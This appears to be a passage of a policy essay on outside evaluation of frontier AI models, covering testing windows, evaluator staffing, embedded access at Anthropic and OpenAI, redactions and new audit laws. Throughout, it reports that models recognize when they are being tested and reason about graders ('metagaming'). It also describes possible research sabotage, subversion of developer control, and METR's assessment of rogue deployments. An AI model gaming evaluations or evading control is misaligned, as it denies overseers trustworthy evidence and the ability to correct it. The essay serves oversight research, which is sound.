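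More time might have helped somewhat. METR thought the wording of its instructions and prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so it could have reworded them, repaired the tasks and rerun the tests. But if Sol's abilities were beyond the range of METR's tasks, METR would have needed longer tasks, and it could hardly have built those and collected human baselines for them in a few extra weeks.

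Apollo Research decided not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it might be in an evaluation. Apollo thought it would learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have been slow to develop. In their summary for the system card, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

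Apollo mainly lacked a suitable method, and it also lacked the time to develop one. It didn't mention staff or credits in its statement. A larger team might have developed the experiments faster, but probably not in eight working days.

AISI did get results on the same model in three working days by asking a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instances of sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. This seems to conflict with what Apollo saw, but the two organizations used different tests. The low rate also isn't very reassuring, because when AISI asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

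AISI tested a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other routes to harm. More time would have eased that limitation, but would have helped less with the others AISI listed, which were that the model might sabotage research too rarely for a test to catch, or might behave well because it recognized the test.

Evaluation awareness was still a concern five weeks after the release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, partly because the model might have known it was being tested. Anthropic had tried to measure this effect by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and repeating its own audits, and some kinds of misaligned behavior became modestly more common. An outside evaluator can't do this through an ordinary API connection, even with a longer testing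 window.

### When extra days help a small team

Extra days help a thinly staffed evaluator most when the work involves a lot of waiting. Suppose a human uplift study runs for four weeks but takes only 15 person-days of the evaluator's own time. A small team could easily do that much work, but the study wouldn't fit in a 10-day window.

Anthropic avoided this problem for Opus 4.6 by running its slow human trials on an earlier snapshot of the model. It then compared automated test scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version. Outsiders could do the same if they got a snapshot early enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while some of its human studies were still unfinished. As a precaution, it treated the model as highly capable in biology, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

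Human baselines also take a long time to collect, but evaluators can often collect them before they have the model. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with the scores of 36 virologists on one test, 19 scientists on a second and 12 on a third, none of whom needed access to GPT-5.6. A longer window helps with baselines mainly when an evaluator has to write new tasks after seeing what a model can do.

Extending a testing window also helps when releases overlap, but only if a quieter period follows. METR had no obvious quiet period in autumn 2026. It published its Hugging Face investigation on August 26 and its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on September 22. By November 5, it had also published Senate testimony, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the results of its three-week exercise at OpenAI.

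If Anthropic had doubled the window for Opus 5.5 by opening it 10 working days earlier, testing would have begun by late August, when METR was finishing the Hugging Face report. If it had closed the window later, the work would have run into October. Publication dates don't show who did each job, so some of METR's staff may have been free. But if the same few people were doing most of this work, the extra days would have added little testing.

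An extension also does little when the model recognizes the tests. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being in an alignment test in 16% of samples in Apollo Research's evaluation, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured a broader behavior it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a suite of evaluations.

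If a model suspects it is being tested, running the tests for 20 days instead of 10 would measure its behavior under that suspicion more precisely, but evaluators most want to know how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI found hardly any metagaming when it took real past conversations and had the new model write the last reply. Outside testers would need the company's user data, or its help, to use this method.

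Even a long testing window may not be enough if access is too narrow. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI is more than eight times as long as METR's window for Opus 5.5. But according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

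Long windows also have a technical drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a lot in 20 business days, so the version that outsiders test may differ from the one the public gets. Evaluators can reduce this problem with a quick check of the final model. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final version.

### Whether a right to access would be enough

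Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testing windows are short and connections limited because developers grant access voluntarily, which leaves evaluators little room to bargain. An evaluator that insisted on 20 days, or publicly refused to do the work in five, might not get access to the next model. Developers can therefore offer whatever terms suit their release schedules.

Chan told Axios that expensive benchmarks also felt like a result of this arrangement, but that claim is less convincing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy an unpublished software flaw for a test, and a right to test models wouldn't lower the price.

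Evaluators may also have their own reasons to accept voluntary terms. METR does its evaluations partly to try out arrangements between developers and outside testers. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it supported doing this without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. An evaluator with this aim might accept a short window even if it did not fear losing access.

The EU code partly tests Chan's argument because it obliges the developers that sign it to give outsiders access. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, these developers must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies or the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption suggests that the drafters expected some developers to have trouble finding one.

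They were probably right to expect this. The hypothetical organization described earlier has 2,750 person-days a year for assessments, enough to put four people on each of 34 releases for 20 working days. If developers released 40 models in a year, it would have to turn six away, and the developers of those models might then qualify for the exemption. The exemption also gives developers less reason to search hard for an evaluator.

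Chan is probably right about the terms of access. A right to access would let evaluators object to a five-day window without risking their next invitation, and perhaps choose the most important models instead of taking the ones on offer. But it would not end the shortage of staff. METR would still have lacked long enough tasks for Sol, and Apollo would still have lacked a test that Opus 4.6 couldn't recognize.

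### Cheaper concessions

A longer testing window can delay a release, and the developer's staff have to support the evaluators for longer. Several other concessions burden the developer less and would often help a small evaluator as much.

Advance notice is the easiest option for a developer, which only has to share its release plans with an organization that has usually signed a nondisclosure agreement. The evaluator can then keep people free and set up its software before the window opens. A team that would otherwise spend the first two of its 10 days on setup gains 25% more time for testing. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex software, which presumably also saved some setup time.

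Apollo couldn't know how Opus 4.6 would react to its tests until it had a checkpoint, so an earlier checkpoint would have been more useful than notice alone. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

A dedicated connection can allow more additional testing than any extension a developer is likely to accept. In the example of five evaluators sharing one connection, each would need 50 days to run as many tests as it could run in 10 days on its own connection. Raising the shared connection's usage limit fivefold would have the same effect as giving each evaluator its own. Both options require more computing, which developers may be short of just before a release. Still, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching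 automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, so it can find a lot of computing for safety work when it wants to.

Faster testing also produces more transcripts, which the same few people have to interpret. If an evaluator is already behind on reading transcripts, a larger limit might achieve nothing. Charnock and colleagues suggest other partial substitutes for time, such as more background information about the model, which makes results quicker to interpret. Evaluators can also get a precise result from fewer samples if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The developer could appoint one employee to handle evaluators' questions.

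A steady schedule would probably help a thinly staffed evaluator most. If four developers each set aside a different three weeks of every quarter, one team could visit all four and have a week to spare. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misalignment risks than assessments of a single model at its public release.

Regular assessments also let evaluators reuse their work. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it had already concluded from its work on GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose two of the risks it studies. So METR could concentrate on whether the new model was an incremental improvement, and it found no risk-critical changes in the model's design or training incentives. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire, so METR didn't have to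 start again.

A fixed schedule can miss a much stronger model that a developer finishes the week after a visit. To address this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes adding a compulsory wait for any substantially more capable model. The developer would register the model's digital fingerprint with an auditor, then wait before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90.

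A ten-day wait would include at most eight working days, fewer than METR had for Opus 5.5. A 90-day wait would be expensive for a developer whose competitors didn't have to wait. But even ten days would guarantee outside evaluators some time with the model before it went into wider use inside the company, provided the developer gave them access when the wait began.

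## What deeper access achieves

A compulsory wait would give evaluators time with a finished model. But some harm can happen while a developer is still training a model or using it in-house, and API access just before release comes too late to prevent it. In 2026 a few evaluators began to get deeper access.

### Apollo Research's case for embedding

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, because most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. But embedded evaluators might also have missed it. They would have needed to examine the right model at the right time, and OpenAI's own staff, who had far more access than any outsider, didn't prevent the attack.

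More generally, Apollo argues that a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor long before release, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' case for assessing whole companies. Apollo adds that models can recognize tests, a problem it ran into with Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns these concerns into four claims that a developer should be able to make. They are about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors:

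1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

An evaluator with only API access can test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires records of what the model did inside the company, but more testing time would not provide either set of records.

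Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders feasibly could, but argues that spotting this kind of deception takes different skills from building models. An outside organization could gather people with those skills and use them at several developers. This is a good argument when specialists are scarce, since otherwise each company would need its own. But as Apollo says, the arrangement works only if many developers take part, and it works less well if the specialists spend months at a time inside one company.

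Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo usually charges for this work, so it has reasons to recommend embedding and to ask for more resources. The warning is still fair, and the cases so far give some idea of how much each condition matters.

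### Four companies in one month

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how much an evaluator can cover without embedding staff at the companies it assesses. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

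METR assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

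METR could hardly have gotten some of its evidence from testing. Companies told it privately about incidents with their agents. They also gave it information about their models' architecture, from which METR concluded that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR says its overall conclusion needed fewer caveats than its earlier ones because of the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access.

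The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could include, after seeing a private report on itself. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

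METR openly described how needing the companies' cooperation affected its report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they probably made the report somewhat more favorable to the companies than one by an evaluator with a legal right to access. METR stood by its conclusions and said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

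### METR's work inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over what they published. EconoTimes added that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

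Anthropic said it couldn't publish some safety-relevant material because it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see this material on the public's behalf and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In METR's first big assessment from inside the company, the public got the conclusions but little of the evidence.

That assessment had started two months before the announcement. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says Anthropic meets this threshold if capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI instead of other inputs such as computing.

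According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 140 person-days, close to the 120 assumed earlier for an assessment. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic gave the team free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

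Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models, and researchers explained what they meant. METR did not ask to use those models and was not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim sounds broader and more certain than METR's.

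The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices about how to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters more, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

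METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried far more ideas because AI made each one quicker to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

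### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The lack of detail about bottlenecks is a serious problem because readers can't check whether METR missed one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be the most alarming finding in the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a naive extrapolation from the results and gets less than a year until AI could fully take over its own improvement.

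Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, didn't see the unredacted report either. Cotra read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Brinsa reported that McCandlish defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might teach rival companies how to accelerate. This concern is reasonable, since a report about dangerously fast progress would be counterproductive if it helped competitors speed up. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

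Anthropic also narrowed the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even a well-staffed evaluator could not have finished it.

The recruitment risk discussed earlier also arose in this project. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no conflict of interest reviewed that person's work, which took a little more staff time.

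### One question at three levels of access

METR examined AI's effect on Anthropic's research three times in 2026, so it's possible to compare what different access produced:

| METR's work | Main material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Private version of the report, answers to questions | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | API access for 10 business days | Preliminary findings, not meant to verify a threshold |
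| Assessment from August to October | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast, probably mostly due to AI |

In the first of these, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR could say the argument was weak but lacked the data to make a better one. By autumn, it could produce its own estimate.

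The autumn assessment probably took much more labor than the review, so its results can't be credited to access alone. But METR couldn't have used more days with the Opus 5.5 API to learn how quickly the scores of unreleased models had risen, or when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. For this question, a person-day spent on these records was almost certainly more informative than one spent running another benchmark.

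Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company's public report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The version METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The comparison took very little work once METR had the document.

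### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements provide narrower access than Anthropic announced. OpenAI gives each evaluator some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs, and the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

Apollo Research's pilot involves six people for four months and covers the four claims about subversion in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, and researchers who could provide context. Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot.

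METR intends to do two assessments. The first concerns misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring may have missed. The second would examine how OpenAI monitors its agents, but METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on it. Concentrating on one large run seems a good use of scarce staff, though problems in smaller runs could go unnoticed.

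Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks, the shortest of those with a published length.

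Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the agreements fall short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November, OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the program met those commitments but took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise. Mowshowitz was still glad about the program, because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, and hoped it would lead to fuller access.

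Employee-level access might not produce more testing at first, because a well-chosen selection of material could keep six people fully occupied for four months. But OpenAI does much of the selecting. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow a lead into a system that nobody thought to put on an agreed list, without having to ask.

### Who controls publication

Developers have given evaluators more freedom to publish as access has deepened, but have kept control over confidential material:

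| Work | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No approval of the report; each company controlled its non-public information |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that redactions mattered |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

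Deeper access can make redaction more of a problem. Evaluators who work inside the company get much of their best evidence from confidential records, so more of their report depends on what the developer will release than if they had used only a public model and learned little that the developer could call confidential.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent an offhand remark from being published as fact, but it also reduces the time saved by deeper access. An employee might answer a question in five minutes, but Apollo could then need several days to prove the answer some other way.

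### How much of METR's staff embedding uses

The six people at Anthropic are about 16% of METR's staff of at least 38, and about 21% of the roughly 29 who could work on evaluations. At six people per developer, METR could serve:

| Staff available for embedding | Developers served |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including management and operations | 6 |
| All 29 technical staff | 4, with five people left over |
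| Half of the technical staff | 2 |

The last row is the most realistic, because METR also needs people for research, new tests and incidents. Embedding six people at each of the four companies in its spring pilot would take 24 of METR's 29 technical staff.

These figures assume that all six work at Anthropic full-time, which they may not. The autumn assessment needed the equivalent of only two and a half people. With teams of that size, half of METR's technical staff could work at five developers at once. But some developers might not welcome an evaluator who had just seen a competitor's secrets, so METR might not be able to move staff freely between developers.

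Visits would let the same staff cover more developers than permanent placements would. Six full-time people at one developer use about 1,320 person-days a year. With about 1,120, METR could carry out eight assessments the size of the autumn one, enough to visit four developers twice a year. Visits are probably the better use of scarce staff for a question like the speed of research, which changes over months. But each visit would probably start with some catching up, and METR would lose the ability to see problems as they happen, which helps with incidents.

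METR mentions no dropped or postponed project in its list of updates, which runs to November 5. It kept publishing other work throughout the eleven weeks, although some of that work may have been done earlier. For example, the monitoring exercise it published in October concerned OpenAI's system as it stood in July. METR also had tentative plans to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026. A long delay would suggest that embedding was taking staff from broader work, but METR could also be waiting for the companies to agree.

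### Whether METR can check Anthropic

A month before Anthropic announced METR's access, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not. The article responded to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges argued that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the comparison to make sense.

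Gyges contrasted METR's roughly 35 employees, few of whom seemed to work directly on evaluations, with Anthropic's thousands, and argued that METR could not even record what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it. This is true if checking means watching everything, but auditors usually work from samples, and METR's small team answered one important question in eleven weeks. The staffing gap is a stronger objection to relying on METR alone for every question about Anthropic, or for every developer.

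Gyges considered the lack of independence the most serious problem. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected to the free tokens and to indirect funding from a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

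The November assessment is some evidence of METR's independence. METR disagreed with Anthropic's public wording and openly criticized the redactions, while noting that such criticism could affect its future access to companies. But this wasn't a very hard test, because Amodei had been warning about AI speeding up AI research since September, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic had misled the public about a danger would be a better test.

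The hardest objection to answer is that METR lacks authority. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic could remove METR if it didn't like what it was hearing, and Gyges would have preferred an auditor with enforceable powers. Publication rights give METR some influence, because a public complaint could embarrass the company. But Anthropic cancelled the computing check and withheld most of the best evidence without breaking any agreement, and more staff wouldn't have changed either decision.

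### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses another problem, how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. METR's autumn assessment illustrates the difference between access and evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An outsider needs good access to see such a figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. An experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may then prove useless.

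In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Cotra considered these roles valuable but thought that companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. The field also has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. If evaluators reach their conclusions by private judgment, other researchers can't find the mistakes or develop better standards.

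Apollo's four claims are meant to provide the missing structure. They are specific enough that one piece of evidence, such as a log of a model trying to disable a safeguard, could refute some of them. Confirming them is harder. For example, to confirm that a model never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would have to trust that the logs were complete and that its searches would have found any attempt.

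Even a numerical claim can be hard to settle. Anthropic's statement in August that the speedup was below two was technically consistent with the 1.97 that METR calculated from the private report. METR's own range for October included values both above and below two. Part of the uncertainty arises because Anthropic's models increasingly saturate the benchmarks. To reduce it, METR would need harder tasks and more time inside the company.

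## Enlarging the supply of evaluators to meet new audit duties

METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. New pledges and laws call for outside work at several developers at once, and one proposal would repeat it every few months:

| Measure | Outside work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An external auditor for each of six companies | Voluntary; companies agreed to hire by December 31, 2026 |
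| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audits of frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Law; audits begin January 1, 2028 |
| Massachusetts Section 164 | Annual compliance audits, plus risk evaluations about every four months | Senate has passed it, House has not; lapses after January 5, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Audits of whether the largest developers manage risk well enough | Unlikely to pass in this Congress |

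The six companies under the Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the external auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

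Anthropic and OpenAI arguably already have auditors. If the other four companies each wanted a team of six from METR, they would need 24 people. METR has about 23 who could work on evaluations and aren't at Anthropic, so most of these companies will probably have to look elsewhere.

Illinois has allowed more time before audits begin. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, almost 18 months before they start, and developers will have to publish audit summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Irwin describes the requirement as fairly light because it measures companies against their own promises.

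The Massachusetts proposal is much more demanding, but it may not survive. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House's version of that bill has no rules for frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. The senator who sponsored the AI provisions is one of the six negotiators, but the House's budget chief has said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills in negotiation. Anthropic also disagrees with other big technology companies over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

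The FRONTIER Act could reduce demand for evaluators before it adds any. A July 2026 version of the bill would block state laws on third-party auditing, and several analysts noticed that it might do so before the federal system was in place, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. An evaluator that had hired staff for state audits could then have no work for them.

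### How many people the audits would need

If a rule like the Massachusetts one applied to all six companies in the Accord, three risk evaluations a year at each company would make 18. (The numbers in this example are made up, except those that come from a real evaluation.) If each evaluation took six people three months, covering one area of risk would take 324 person-months, or 27 people working full-time for a year. Covering four areas, such as biology, computer security, loss of control and automated AI research, would take 108 people.

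The result depends mostly on how big each evaluation is:

| Size of each evaluation | Person-days | People for one area | People for four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for three weeks | 30 | 2 to 3 | about 10 |
| METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic | about 140 | about 11 | about 46 |
| Six people for three months | 330 | 27 | 108 |
| Six people for four months | 440 | 36 | 144 |

The smallest evaluations would be the size of the exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring. Existing evaluators could probably manage 18 of these a year in each area. The largest would be the size of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. Each of these would end just as the next one began, so the evaluators would effectively be permanent.

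In the middle case, covering one area of risk would occupy nearly all of METR's 29 or so technical staff, and four areas would need almost four times as many people. The British AISI has more than 100 staff, about as many as four areas would need, but it has its own work to do for the British government.

Even 108 evaluators may be too few. The hypothetical organization described earlier spends half its time on research and building tests, and if evaluators here did the same, four areas would need 216 people. The estimate also leaves out work that can't be scheduled in advance. Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews after serious incidents and major releases, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Curi reported that OpenAI's voluntary plan for reporting incidents would bring in outside auditors for the more complex ones.

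The estimate of 108 people could also be too high. The Massachusetts provision covers only the most capable models, so fewer than six companies might have to comply. Evaluating three companies in four areas would take 54 people. Evaluators could also reuse their work. If the second and third evaluations at a company each took half as much labor as the first, six companies would need 72 people.

The number of evaluators needed also depends on timing. If all the evaluations started on the same day, the four areas would need 144 people for three months, followed by a month with no evaluations. Staggering the starts would spread the same work over the whole year, so 108 people could do it.

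Annual compliance audits would add little to the demand for evaluators if they were the size of METR's autumn assessment. Six a year would take about four people, and only about 38 even if each audit took ten times as long. The frequent risk evaluations create most of the demand and require the scarcest skills.

### Accreditation and specialist grades

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties, so an organization could qualify to test biological risks without expertise in computer security. They would add an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

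Accreditation mainly makes permission easier to get, because a developer could accept the accreditor's judgment instead of vetting each new evaluator itself. It doesn't train anyone, but it might help evaluators use their most experienced people more sparingly. In the earlier breakdown of an assessment, choosing the tests and judging the results took 30 of the 120 person-days. If the same share held here, 27 of the 108 people would need senior skills and the other 81 could be more junior.

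That would make recruiting much easier, though 27 senior people is still about as many as METR's whole technical staff. The division also does not include the time senior people would spend supervising the others.

Setting up a program to certify evaluators takes time. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, that would have a state agency certify independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The Assembly gave final agreement on August 30, 2026, which would leave the agency 16 months. Once certified, the organizations would still need to hire staff and win developers' trust.

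The standards could be too strict or too lax. If they required several years of experience with frontier models, few people outside the developers and existing evaluators would qualify. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 conditions are an obvious starting point, but Bak-Coleman found gaps in them beyond those about employment. For example, AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a developer's competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also can't stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of being invited back.

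A government that adopted AEF-1 unchanged would officially approve these gaps. It would also favor existing evaluators, some of whom helped write the conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest one safeguard that doesn't have to wait for a new law. AI companies, donors, investors and insurers could pay for independent checks on audit quality and publish the results.

### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, pay them from a fee that companies could opt in to, and choose the auditor for each job.

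This would probably help new evaluators most. A new organization has to find a donor or developer willing to take a chance on it. The clearinghouse could pay it to do a small audit first, then a larger one if that went well. The clearinghouse would also know when every audit was due, so it could stagger them. In the example above, that would reduce the number of people needed from 144 to 108.

The optional fee is the weak point. A company that opts in can presumably opt out again, and would be most tempted to after a bad report. A compulsory fee would fix this but would probably be harder to get through Congress, which already seems unlikely to pass the FRONTIER Act.

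The Federation of American Scientists also worries about political influence on government agencies. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new constraints on the agencies' independence and expertise, and it wants private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight might face the same political pressure, with more serious results, because it would control which evaluators got paid. An evaluator with several private funders to choose from could at least turn to another if it lost one.

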